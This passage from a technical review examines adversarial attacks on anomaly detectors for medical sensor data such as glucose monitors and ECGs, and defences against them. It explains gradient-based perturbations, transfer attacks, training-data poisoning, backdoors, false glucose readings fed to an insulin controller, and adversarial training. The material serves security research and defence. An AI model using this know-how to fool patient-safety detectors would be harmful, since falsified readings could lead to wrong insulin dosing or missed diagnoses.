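Here x is the original input, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function discards the size of each gradient component, so every input value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full budget. In one test on handwritten digits, the budget was a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits legible. A network that misread about 1% of the unaltered digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones.

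Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. It recalculates the gradient after each step and moves any value that strays outside the budget back to the edge. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed PGD as the reference for all attacks that use gradients, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack. However, a detector that withstands PGD may still have weaknesses that the search did not find.

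Both methods need the model's gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks. Such an attacker can build a substitute model for the same task, craft the change on it and use that change against the real model. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to respond to similar patterns, even when their designs differ. This effect, called transfer, weakens the protection a manufacturer gets from keeping its model secret.

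### Crafted changes and random noise

A linear detector shows why a crafted change does so much more damage than noise. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

To raise the score, the attacker adds ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each input with a negative weight. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is:

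ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Independent random errors with a standard deviation of ε push in both directions and partly cancel. The score then shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of:

ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

With 100 weights of 1, the crafted change moves the score by 100ε and the noise typically moves it by about 10ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the score is 8 below the threshold. The crafted change adds 10 and triggers a false alarm. The noise's effect on the score has a standard deviation of 1, so the chance that it adds the 8 needed is less than one in a trillion. The detector would therefore pass any practical test with noise at this level but still fail against an attack of the same size per input.

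The gap grows with the number of inputs. The table assumes equal weights of 1, which give the largest possible ratio.

| Input | Values | Crafted shift | Typical noise shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of CGM readings | 6 | 6ε | 2.4ε | 2.4 |
| The example above | 100 | 100ε | 10ε | 10 |
| Ten seconds of ECG at 300 samples a second | 3,000 | 3,000ε | 55ε | 55 |

A detector that uses only six glucose readings therefore gives an attacker much less of this advantage than one that reads a raw ECG. With six readings, random noise alone would match the crafted shift in about 0.7% of windows, or twice a day, so a noise test would probably reveal the weakness. If all the weights have the same sign, a steady sensor bias of ε moves the score exactly as far as an attacker could.

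Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest crafted change to alter the output of a linear classifier with d inputs. They extended the result to classifiers whose decision boundary curves only slightly, and found that it predicted the behaviour of image networks well, even though these networks are not linear. In their analysis, an attacker who can steer the change only within a random 1% of the possible directions needs a change about ten times as large as the smallest one, which may still be hard to notice.

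Training on random noise did little to protect the networks in the digit experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random noise, limited to the same size as the attack's changes, and these networks still misread 86.2% and 90.4% of the digits altered by the attack.

Testing a detector with random noise gives some information about its vulnerability to attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a linear model's error rate in noise determines the distance from an input to the nearest one the model gets wrong, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes a 1% error rate, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. For an image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is at distance 5.54, more than 20 times as far away.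 The image networks they tested came close to this relationship, so they concluded that attacks and noise expose the same underlying weakness.

The formula also shows that passing a noise test provides little reassurance. If a linear model with 3,072 input values makes no errors on 300 noisy copies of one input, the rule of three puts its error rate at no more than about 1%. The nearest error could then be only 2.3 standard deviations of the noise away. Changing each input value by about 4% of the noise level would be enough to reach it. A million noisy copies without an error would raise that 4% to only about 8%.

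### Altered ECGs that clinicians still read correctly

The best-known medical demonstration is *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* by Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. They attacked a neural network that sorts single-lead ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. The data came from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, which an entry using this type of network had won. The network classified about 88% of unaltered recordings correctly.

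Ordinary PGD moves neighbouring samples up or down independently, which leaves small square steps in the trace that no heart produces. Han and colleagues therefore averaged the change over neighbouring samples and searched for the smooth change that would mislead the network most. This white-box attack changed the network's classification of 74% of the test recordings that it had classified correctly before the attack. For atrial fibrillation, they specifically sought a classification of "normal", which could leave a patient untreated and at risk of stroke.

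Two specialists then looked at 250 pairs, each with an original recording and its altered version. On average, they put both recordings in the same class for 246.5 pairs, so the changes had little effect on what a doctor would see. In a separate test, they tried to tell altered recordings from originals. They identified 95% of those made with ordinary PGD but only 62% of the smooth ones, where guessing would give 50%. This test was easier than real practice because the specialists had the original for comparison.

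The attack also worked with many slightly different waveforms. Han and colleagues made 1,000 variants of one altered recording by adding small random changes and smoothing the result, and all of them still misled the network. Some additional sensor noise would therefore not reliably undo an attack.

Later work still tests ECG models against these smooth changes. *CPR* (2025) notes that frequency-based filters do not remove them because the changes resemble parts of a real heartbeat. To make their training distortions more realistic, Yang and colleagues alter a compressed, learned representation of the ECG and convert it back into a waveform, since direct changes to the raw signal often look physiologically impossible.

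### Satellites, a Mars rover and servers

Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, attacked detectors that learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it. These are closer to the designs described earlier than the classifier with named categories that Han and colleagues attacked. They used recordings from two satellites, a Mars rover and computer servers, along with one synthetic dataset, but no medical data. They changed the input by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

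| Data | F1 without attack | F1 under white-box PGD | F1 under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| Soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| Servers | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

Tariq and colleagues crafted the changes for the transferred attacks on a simpler substitute model. These attacks did somewhat less damage than the white-box attacks. The researchers warn that an attacker may not be able to get suitable data to train the substitute for a closed-loop system, such as an artificial pancreas.

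The main effect was a large number of false alarms. This is expected because many of these detectors use prediction error as the anomaly score, so an attack that makes the predictions worse raises the score. To hide an anomaly, an attacker would have to make abnormal data easier to predict. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about false alarms than about missed anomalies.

The exact scores for the synthetic data are doubtful. Tariq and colleagues write that the detector classified everything as anomalous. That would give 100% recall and about 1% precision, because about 1% of the data is anomalous, but their table lists 50% recall and 48.5% precision. The plotted anomaly scores, which stay above the threshold throughout the attack, are better evidence than the F1 score.

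The operator of the second satellite, South Korea's KOMPSAT-5, was using the detector. Prediction errors rose between 5-fold and 42-fold across ten subsystems. The detector's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, which was offline while they looked for a defence.

Newer detectors have the same problem. In white-box tests by Liu and colleagues, an attack cut one detector's F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084 on one benchmark and from 0.575 to 0.253 on another. The scores fell this low even though the tests used point adjustment, which tends to inflate them. These benchmarks were not medical either.

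Liu and colleagues also question the usual limit on how much each value may change, because it treats a small shift in time as a large change. Suppose six glucose readings are 100, 100, 110, 120, 130 and 130 mg/dL. If the same rise arrives five minutes later, the readings are 100, 100, 100, 110, 120 and 130. Three of the six differ by 10 mg/dL, although the shape is the same. A test that allows changes of only 5 mg/dL per reading would exclude this delay, so a detector could pass the test and still be vulnerable to the delay. Liu and colleagues instead use dynamic time warping, which lines up similar parts of two series before measuring the difference. The distance between these two series is then zero.

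### Forging the shape of a heartbeat

Some recent work uses visible changes instead. Jia and Liao (2025) argue in *SCAR* that tiny jitter is a poor model of a serious attack because a cardiologist would dismiss it as interference. They computed one smooth, visible change that they could add to any patient's ECG. It was 10 to 20 times the usual limit for invisible attacks, but stayed within limits meant to keep the waveform plausible.

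A single change that works across patients is a universal perturbation. It doesn't require the attacker to recalculate anything for each recording. Jia and Liao compared theirs with a simpler method that designs the change first and smooths it afterwards:

| Network under attack | Success rate of SCAR | Success rate of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| The network used to design the change | 82.5% | 80.3% |
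| A different design (ResNet), same dataset | 58.1% | 16.6% |
| A hybrid design, same dataset | 31.0% | 34.8% |
| The original type of network, second dataset | 29.2% | 25.3% |
| The original type of network, third dataset | 35.4% | 31.1% |

The attack's success rate fell by more than half from the original network to three of the four other targets, so a white-box test would overstate how well it works against an unfamiliar model. Building plausibility into the search gave a large advantage only against the ResNet.

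In 90.2% of the successful attacks, the network reported a heart attack, although Jia and Liao had not chosen that outcome. The calculated change had raised part of the trace just after the main spike, which is a recognised sign of a heart attack. This was apparently the easiest way to mislead the network.

This failure differs from the one that Han and colleagues found. Their altered recordings still showed the original rhythm, and the network misread them. Given a convincing forgery of a heart attack, the network reads the trace correctly but misdiagnoses the patient, and a doctor who has only the trace could make the same mistake. How convincing the forgeries are is uncertain. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found changes of this size plausible, but they give no counts like those from the specialists in the earlier study.

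An attack may not need to alter the signal. In *ConformalShift*, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) made one adaptive ECG monitor miss 4 of 6 selected abnormal beats and another miss 6 of 10, without changing any waveform.

### What is particular to signals from the body

Most research on adversarial examples began with images, where the changes must be very small because a person looking at the picture could notice larger ones. A person can't tell from a glucose reading of 85 mg/dL that the true value is 60, so an attacker changing a single reading only has to keep it plausible, which allows much larger changes.

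Physiology limits the attacker's choices, because glucose cannot double in five minutes and a heartbeat has a recognisable shape. Evidence from images suggests that such limits help. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that restricting crafted inputs to realistic ones cut the resulting errors by 90% on a controlled image task. The remaining errors tended to lie close to the true boundary between two classes. This is less reassuring for a glucose monitor, because its alarm matters most for readings close to the boundary, such as those between 65 and 75 mg/dL.

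Links between signals also constrain an attack, because altering only one signal may create a contradiction. Glucose should eventually respond to insulin, and the pulse in a finger should follow the heartbeat in the ECG. Some links are exact, such as the rule that the voltage in lead II of a standard ECG equals the sum of those in leads I and III. The plausibility limits Jia and Liao list omit this rule, so a simple check might expose some of their forgeries. Links involving glucose are much looser. A rise in glucose despite recent insulin could mean a false reading, an unannounced meal or a blocked tube.

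Most detectors also use recent input when they evaluate a new reading. In a detector that takes half an hour of CGM data, each reading appears in six successive windows. This makes a precise attack harder, because one altered value has to work in all six and the attacker must choose it before the later readings arrive. Han and colleagues did not face the second difficulty, because they had the complete recording in advance. But the overlap also means that one false value influences the detector for half an hour, and in an artificial pancreas its effects last longer. The controller doses insulin based on the false reading, the insulin acts for hours, and the later readings then reflect a real change in the patient.

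Many devices work without anyone checking the signal. Han and colleagues point out that doctors cannot review the huge number of ECGs that consumer devices produce. The specialists in their study could spot 95% of the cruder forgeries, but that protects a patient only if a specialist looks at the ECG. An artificial pancreas adjusts insulin mostly without the wearer's attention, so an attack that looks absurd on a chart could still work if the software accepts it.

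### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the detector's training by adding or altering examples, which is called data poisoning. The damage appears once the model is in use. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes attacks that lower overall performance and others that cause particular errors. Some reduce accuracy for only one subgroup. A test with few members of that subgroup could easily miss the damage, just as it could miss a weakness that arose naturally.

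An attacker can target a detector's threshold as well as its model. Suppose a detector flags readings that differ from its forecast by more than 15 mg/dL, the 99th percentile of its training errors. If an attacker adds poisoned examples with errors of 40 mg/dL until they make up 2% of the training data, the 99th percentile, and therefore the threshold, rises to 40 mg/dL. The detector would then no longer flag an error of 24 mg/dL, even if its forecasts had not changed.

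A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger pattern, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal a backdoor unless the test data contain the trigger. NIST notes that the attacker usually needs to influence both the training data and the later input. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes a demonstration on models that interpret brain signals, and warns that the growing use of publicly shared models gives attackers more opportunities.

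Detectors that keep learning after installation are exposed to attack for longer. Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, tested one that monitors the vibration of a cooling fan. By falsifying the sensor's readings during training, they made the detector accept an abnormal vibration as normal. They exploited a feature meant to make the detector more practical. When it detected a new pattern during training, it treated the pattern as a second normal way for the machine to run and learned that too.

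A fan is much simpler than a patient, but the same trade-off would apply to a medical device that adapts to its wearer. The monitor will raise false alarms if it doesn't learn the wearer's new habits, but learning them without a check means it can also learn a pattern that an attacker supplied.

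## Whether attackers can reach the sensor data of real devices

Most of the attacks in the previous section used recorded data that the researchers could change freely. To attack a device in use, someone would first have to get false data into it. The difficulty depends on the route a reading takes from the body to the model.

### The route from body to model

In SmartGuard, the route is a single Bluetooth link from sensor to pump. The dose-advice software d-Nav can have a much longer one. According to Mitra and colleagues, it can receive readings through the cloud service of a linked glucose meter, and its model can run on the user's phone or on a server. False data could enter such a system in several places:

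| Step | What would have to fail |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Someone disturbs the measurement, or the sensor accepts changes from a device that has no right to make them |
| Radio link | The receiver cannot tell a forged or altered message from a real one |
| Phone | Malicious software gets past the phone's protections and reaches the app's data |
| Cloud service | An intruder gets in with a stolen password or through a software flaw |
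| Model | An intruder changes the model or its settings, so that even correct readings give wrong results |

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 FDA-authorised products. It found some weaknesses that attackers can exploit only at close range, such as within Bluetooth range, and others that they can exploit over the internet. An attacker who has to be near the victim can attack only a few people, but a flaw in a cloud service could expose all its users at once.

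The weak point in a medical system may be a non-medical part, such as an ordinary computer. IDx-DR is software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Elnawawy and colleagues found no known security flaws in the camera it uses, but the camera came with a computer running Windows 7, which has known flaws. They add that medical devices typically do not get routine security updates.

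An attacker can alter a reading after the sensor has taken it, or disturb the sensor so that it takes a wrong one, as a patient does accidentally by sleeping on a continuous glucose monitor. Software can check whether a reading has changed since the sensor took it. This check doesn't help when the sensor was disturbed, because the wrong number is the sensor's original output and there is no correct one to compare it with.

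There is little evidence that anyone can disturb a glucose sensor deliberately and with precision. Elnawawy and colleagues write that electromagnetic radiation could do it, but the study they cite is about ordinary mobile phones making home glucose meters less accurate.

### Known weaknesses in products on the market

Mitra and colleagues judged that 11 of 15 products that use machine learning were vulnerable to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds a model false input during use. They relied on public documents and databases of known security flaws, and did not attack any products. For 11 products, they cite a published weakness in something the product can connect to, such as an Android phone, a camera or a hospital image server. For the other four, they list only a general channel, such as Bluetooth or the internet.

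So the figure counts products that can connect to something with a known weakness. An attack's success also depends on whether the user has updated the phone and whether the product checks its input. Makers seldom disclose their algorithms, so the reviewers often had to guess them. Their table marks at least seven of the 15 as best guesses. For the One Drop glucose system, the 2024 review lists one type of neural network and the 2025 review lists another as a guess, although several researchers worked on both reviews.

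Mitra and colleagues also read the summaries that makers file with the FDA. For over 65% of the devices with machine learning, the summary either omitted how the maker had assessed security or described an inadequate method. Elnawawy and colleagues had put this share above 80% a year earlier. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, but such mentions have become more common since. Some makers may have done a thorough assessment without describing it in a public summary.

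### False glucose readings in experiments

*Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on insulin delivery, using a test rig built around a commercial continuous glucose monitor (CGM). Pumps push fluid past the sensor, and a computer adjusts the fluid's glucose level every minute to match a virtual patient's. A phone sends the sensor's readings to OpenAPS, an open-source controller that sets the insulin dose, and a simulator calculates how the virtual patient responds.

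Bird and colleagues then used a phone app to replace the sensor's readings with higher ones for part of a run. The average error of the readings rose from 3.6% to 18.8%, and the controller recommended more insulin. Sensors normally shut down when readings look abnormal or change too fast, but this one kept working, even when the attack occasionally lapsed and the return to true readings caused sudden drops in the signal. The team reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

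The average error stayed below 20% even under attack. Bird and colleagues cite that limit as a clinical performance criterion, so the sensor would have passed an accuracy test based on average error while it was sending false data.

The experiment was small, with one virtual adult, one meal, three repeats and no real insulin pump. Bird and colleagues say that life-threatening low blood sugar could follow if nobody noticed the attack, but they did not measure this. The test does show that a sensor on the market can pass on false readings without raising an alarm, which a review of documents cannot establish.

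Elnawawy and colleagues looked at the other end of the route, where a model turns readings into a forecast. They wanted to know how often false readings would make a model forecast high glucose for a person whose glucose was normal or low, since that mistake leads to too much insulin. The product they had in mind, DreaMed Advisor Pro, does not disclose its algorithm. As a stand-in, they used a published forecasting network and public data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The attacker could alter only the CGM readings but could see other data, such as meals and insulin doses. The table gives the share of forecasts that the attack turned into "high":

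| True glucose | Situation | Least affected person | Most affected person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The attack worked less often after meals, when the threshold for "high" is 180 mg/dL instead of 125, because the readings had to change more. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that models were harder to mislead for people with a richer history in the data, but they did not test this.

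These changes were much larger than the ones in the previous section. The false readings had to lie between the threshold for "high" and 499 mg/dL, so a true value of 60 became at least 125. Forecasting high glucose is a reasonable response to a run of high readings, so the experiment shows how much damage false data can do more than it shows any special weakness of neural networks. The researchers describe limits on the level of each reading but not on how fast it changes, so a simple check for impossible jumps might have caught some of the false data.

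Elnawawy and colleagues also assumed access to the Bluetooth link, citing flaws that others had reported. They changed values in a dataset and did not break into a working system.

### Adversarial beats on a live ECG

Attacks on the signal itself are harder to carry out. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021; journal version January 2026), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues tested "adversarial beats", short precomputed signals that make a neural network mistake a normal heartbeat for an abnormal one. They added these signals to a healthy volunteer's ECG before the equipment digitized it, so no later check of the data could have shown the change.

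On stored recordings, one version of the signal misled the network 65.4% of the time and another 56.2%. On the live ECG, the researchers added 40 adversarial beats in each two-minute trial. This produced only about five extra abnormal beats with the first version and three with the second, or success rates of roughly 13% and 8%. The researchers suggest that electrical noise and imprecise timing explain part of the drop in success.

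The effect was also small compared with the network's ordinary mistakes. Without an attack, the network labelled about 12 of the volunteer's 150 heartbeats in each trial as abnormal, and the first version of the attack raised this to about 16.

Ono and colleagues conclude that the attack would need a member of hospital staff with physical access to the device and inside knowledge of the model. They also accept that an ECG specialist looking at the trace would probably become suspicious. Specialists found the smooth changes made by Han and colleagues hard to spot, but Han and colleagues did not have to produce them on a live signal. Success on a stored recording is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a patient.

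### The dispute over realism

Sceptics argue that anyone with enough access to falsify sensor data could do harm more simply. Insulin pump recalls support this argument, because an attacker who can control the insulin directly doesn't need to mislead a model. Mitra and colleagues describe a recall, in the FDA's most serious class, that affected more than 90,000 users because of a possible security weakness in the pumps' remote controls. Another recall covered more than 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and control the insulin.

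Sceptics also note that no public report appears to describe a patient harmed by deliberately altered sensor data. In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system, and the incidents reported in 2026 were of other kinds. SC Media's *Medtronic warns patients of data exposure following April cyberattack* (2026) reports that intruders had access to Medtronic's corporate network for nearly a week in April and may have taken patients' health data, but that the company says its devices were unaffected. In Poland, health care accounts for one in five serious cyber incidents, and Rzeczpospolita's *Nie tylko kradzież danych* (2026) reports that these have so far led only to leaked data.

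*It's not just supermarkets* (Lotz, 2026) describes the closest recent case. In November 2026, hackers raised the temperature limits in French cold rooms and put stores of blood plasma at risk. Alarms caught the change before it did any damage. The case shows that some attackers are willing to tamper with equipment that patients depend on. It also fits the sceptics' argument, because the hackers changed the settings directly and did not have to mislead a detector.

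The lack of known victims is limited evidence that no attacks have happened, because attacks could go unrecognized. If false readings caused severe hypoglycemia, the device's log would show high glucose followed by a dose of insulin suited to those readings. A doctor would probably suspect miscounted carbohydrates or a faulty sensor. Without a blood test from the same hour, the doctor might have no evidence that the readings were false.

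People who take the threat seriously reply that connected products give attackers more ways in. DreaMed Advisor Pro works with nine CGM models and every approved finger-prick meter, on phones that the maker does not control. The maker cannot test every combination, and attackers may be able to use several minor flaws together. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that even a phone flaw that only exposes a person's meals and insulin doses would help an attacker choose believable glucose values. Better-protected pumps could also make the sensor a more attractive target. The case study by Elnawawy and colleagues assumes that the pump and cloud server are already secure.

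Simple limits also miss false readings that are plausible. Suppose a sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high, the reverse of the earlier example, and the controller aims for 110. If nothing else intervenes, the controller keeps adding insulin until the display shows 110, when true glucose is 60. An alarm set at 70 would not sound.

### Attackers who want money

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued that attackers are more likely to want money than to want to hurt a patient, the motive both sides of this argument tend to assume. US insurers use software to screen claims, and some health care providers already choose billing codes that pay more than the treatment they gave warrants. A provider could also alter an image or a record so that the software approves a claim. A company testing a drug could alter the readings from patients' wearable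 sensors after treatment to make the drug look effective.

This weakens the objection about access, because these people handle the data as part of their work. A simpler way to injure someone would not help them. Ono and colleagues give similar examples for ECGs, such as a patient who hides an arrhythmia to avoid the cost of treatment, or hospital staff who create one to bill for extra procedures.

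The argument is still mostly a prediction. Finlayson and colleagues had found no advanced attacks of this kind in health care by March 2019, and they offer evidence only that cruder fraud is common. Their examples also fit diagnosis, insurance and drug trials better than an artificial pancreas, where it is hard to see who would profit from a false glucose reading.

Finlayson and colleagues were unsure how soon to act. Early rules might commit the field to a mistaken idea of the threat and delay useful products. But medical software is hard to update, so defences added later may reach patients slowly.

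On the present evidence, attacks on the glucose readings of an artificial pancreas are possible but probably very rare. The FreeStyle Libre recall suggests that a faulty sensor is a greater danger than an attack for most users. The main reason to protect the data is that one flaw in a popular sensor or cloud service could affect many people at once.

### What encryption and authentication can solve

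Encryption prevents outsiders from reading a message but does not always prevent them from altering it. Authentication lets the pump detect altered readings. The sensor and the pump share a secret key, which the sensor uses to calculate a short code from each reading. The pump repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the codes differ. A random guess at a 64-bit code has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of being correct. If each message also carries a counter, the pump can reject a genuine reading that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

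When built properly, these measures protect against forged and altered messages on the radio link and the internet. Many known flaws are in basic protections like these. Mitra and colleagues examined 140 US government security alerts from 1999 to 2018 that were potentially related to medical devices. Poor handling of passwords and authentication and weak control over permissions were among the most common problems. A better detector would be a poor substitute for fixing these problems.

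Authentication shows which device sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the reading is true. In the test by Bird and colleagues, the false values replaced the true ones on the sensor itself, so protecting only the link to the receiver would not have exposed them. The sensor would also have to check who is allowed to change its data. Malicious software on a phone can alter a reading after the app has verified it. The adversarial beats entered the ECG before there was any digital data to protect. An attacker can also block the signal, which leaves a gap in the controller's data.

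Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a digital fingerprint of the data at the moment of capture. If the data that reached the model do not match the fingerprint, someone changed them after capture. This would help investigators recognise an attack that might otherwise pass for a sensor fault, if the attacker cannot also alter the stored fingerprint. Like authentication, a fingerprint cannot reveal a disturbance that occurred before capture.

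The detector therefore still has to handle wrong readings from the right device. Sensor faults produce such readings too, and a patient whose CGM reads 50 mg/dL too high needs the same protection whatever the cause. But an attacker, unlike a fault, may study the detector and choose values that it accepts.

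## Training detectors to resist attacks

Developers can search for input changes that a detector would wrongly accept, and train the detector on them. This makes attacks harder, but it takes more data and computing, often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and rarely guarantees that attacks will fail.

### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training selects the model weights that give the smallest average error on the training data. Adversarial training selects the weights that give the smallest average error after an attacker has made the most damaging change within the perturbation budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* expressed this in 2017 as one problem inside another:

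min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training example x with correct label y, the software runs an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the change δ, within the budget ε, that raises the loss L most. It then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered example. It has to repeat the attack throughout training, because a change that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights.

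With ten PGD steps per example, each update to the model's weights takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The model also has to be larger, because classifying altered inputs correctly requires a more complicated boundary than classifying ordinary ones.

Training a detector to resist attacks can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose an alarm should sound when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, and an attacker can shift a reading by up to 10 mg/dL. A displayed value of 75 could then come from a true value of 66. To catch every low, the detector has to sound an alarm at any reading below 80, so it also gives a false alarm when the true value is 75.

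Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered ECGs by widely varying amounts. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) found that it reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 58.4% on 12-lead recordings, but only from 83.8% to 83.4% on single-lead recordings. They suspect that their networks were too small for the 12-lead task. *CPR* (2025) found almost no loss of accuracy on another 12-lead dataset.

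### Why resistance takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a model can need far more examples to resist attacks than to classify ordinary inputs. Their proof uses simple Gaussian data with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example has d values, which scatter around an average pattern θ in class +1 and around −θ in class −1, with noise of standard deviation σ.

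Schmidt and colleagues chose the noise level so that a single training example is enough for an error rate of 1% on ordinary inputs. If an attacker can change each value by up to ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to:

ε² × √d

No training method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any method gets about half of the attacked inputs wrong, which is no better than guessing.

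A hypothetical case shows where the extra need comes from. Suppose each example has 10,000 values. Each value averages +1 across one class and −1 across the other, with a noise standard deviation of 5. To set its weights, the detector flips the sign of examples from the second class, then averages all its training examples.

| Training examples | Error without attack | Error with changes of up to 0.25 per value |
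|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 53% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | 8% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 0.04% |

After training on one example, the detector's weights are mostly noise. This hardly matters for an ordinary input, because the errors largely cancel. But the damage from an attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, as in the linear detector described earlier, and noise makes that sum about four times as large as it should be. Training on more examples averages out the noise.

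The amount of extra training data needed grows with the length of the input, because of the √d in the formula, so it is much greater for a raw ECG than for six CGM readings. The theorem does not specify its constants, so a developer cannot use it to calculate how many patients are needed. It also assumes that examples are independent, but thousands of readings from one patient are not independent.

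Real data can be easier or harder than the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues found that when every input value is +1 or −1, rounding each value before classification removed the need for extra training data. This may explain why adversarial training works well on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. On small colour photographs, their network resisted almost every attack on its training images but only 47% of those on new images, a sign of too little training data. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives 79% as the best result for later networks on the same kind of photographs, though against smaller changes to the images. Like photographs, medical signals take many values, but medical datasets are usually much smaller.

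### ROAST: fewer patients, higher recall

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on fewer patients because they hypothesized that a detector trained on everyone learns too broad a definition of normal. One person in their glucose data often had readings above 130 mg/dL without any attack. A detector that learns to accept such readings will also accept many false ones.

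ROAST, published in March 2026 and later revised, first simulates an attack on each patient's data. It scores each altered reading by squaring the change and multiplying the result by a weight for that vital sign. The sequence of scores forms the patient's risk profile. An algorithm then sorts the profiles into two groups, and the detector is trained only on patients in the group where attacks succeed less often, which the researchers call "less vulnerable".

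A detector that learns what is normal from patients' data might define it too narrowly and raise false alarms. Some researchers therefore add adversarial examples made from the same patients' data, such as a reading of 110 mg/dL raised to 125. The detector trains on these examples without labels, so they slightly widen the range of readings it treats as normal. Poisoned training data can also widen this range, so the number of added examples and the size of the changes matter.

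The revised paper covers five detectors and four attacks. The detectors include the one-class support vector machine described earlier and k-nearest neighbours, which scores an input by its distance from the most similar training examples. The detectors protect models that forecast glucose levels, death in hospital and sepsis.

| Dataset | False signal | Patients kept | Largest gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
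| OhioT1DM | Glucose | 3 of 12 | 27.8% (nearest neighbours) |
| MIMIC | Pacemaker rate | 889 of 13,000 | 89.8% (one-class support vector machine) |
| PhysioNet sepsis data | Heart rate | 11,299 of 40,336 | 3.13% (one-class support vector machine) |

Average recall rose by 16.2% in the black-box setting and 5.89% in the white-box setting, with 72% to 93% fewer patients in training. These are relative gains, so a rise of 16.2% would take a recall of 50% to about 58%. One result, a gain of 89.8%, accounts for much of the black-box average. If that average covers the nine detector-dataset pairs in the original tests, the other eight gained about 7% on average.

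The choice of patients seemed to matter. Detectors trained on randomly chosen patients, or on the more vulnerable group, had lower recall, even though their training data also included adversarial examples. The comparison with training on all patients is less clear. Elnawawy and colleagues describe that baseline as using only unaltered data, so the gain over it could come partly from the adversarial examples.

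Training on fewer patients was also faster, but on the glucose data it saved at most 22 minutes. Simulating the attacks beforehand took about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours for all 12.

### Testing the ROAST result

The attacker in these tests targeted the forecasting model and did not know a detector was checking the input. "White-box" here means full knowledge of the forecasting model only. The results therefore do not show how ROAST would perform against an attacker who chooses false readings that the detector accepts. For the same reason, they do not contradict Schmidt and colleagues, whose attacker can make the worst possible change to the input of the model under test.

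The alarm threshold is a bigger problem for everyday use. The settings listed for the nearest-neighbour detector and the one-class support vector machine treat half of the training examples as anomalous, which puts the threshold at about the median training score. On new data exactly like its training data, such a detector would flag about half of all inputs, or 144 CGM readings a day. The share of genuine readings flagged could be lower, because the training data also contain adversarial examples, but it would have to be far lower for a person to tolerate the alarms.

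Precision is also poor. In the original black-box tests, it fell in only one of nine cases, from 59.4% to 56.5%. But even 59.4% means 68 false flags for every 100 true ones, on test data that contain many attacks. In real use, where attacks are rare, almost every flag would be false. In the revised paper, the nearest-neighbour detector's precision under one white-box attack fell from 60% with ordinary training to 39% with ROAST, or 156 false flags for every 100 true ones.

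### The patients left out of training

On the glucose data, the method uses three people's data to define what is normal for everyone. Two of them had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings in the dataset. The person with the lowest ratio was among the nine left out. The method may therefore exclude the people whose glucose is hardest to control, who most need a reliable monitor.

Elnawawy and colleagues checked whether leaving the more vulnerable patients out of training was unfair to them, and found that it raised their overall recall, the share of attacks detected, from 0.65 to 0.71. The benefit was not uniform. In one PGD result, recall was 0.62 with ROAST and 0.65 with ordinary training.

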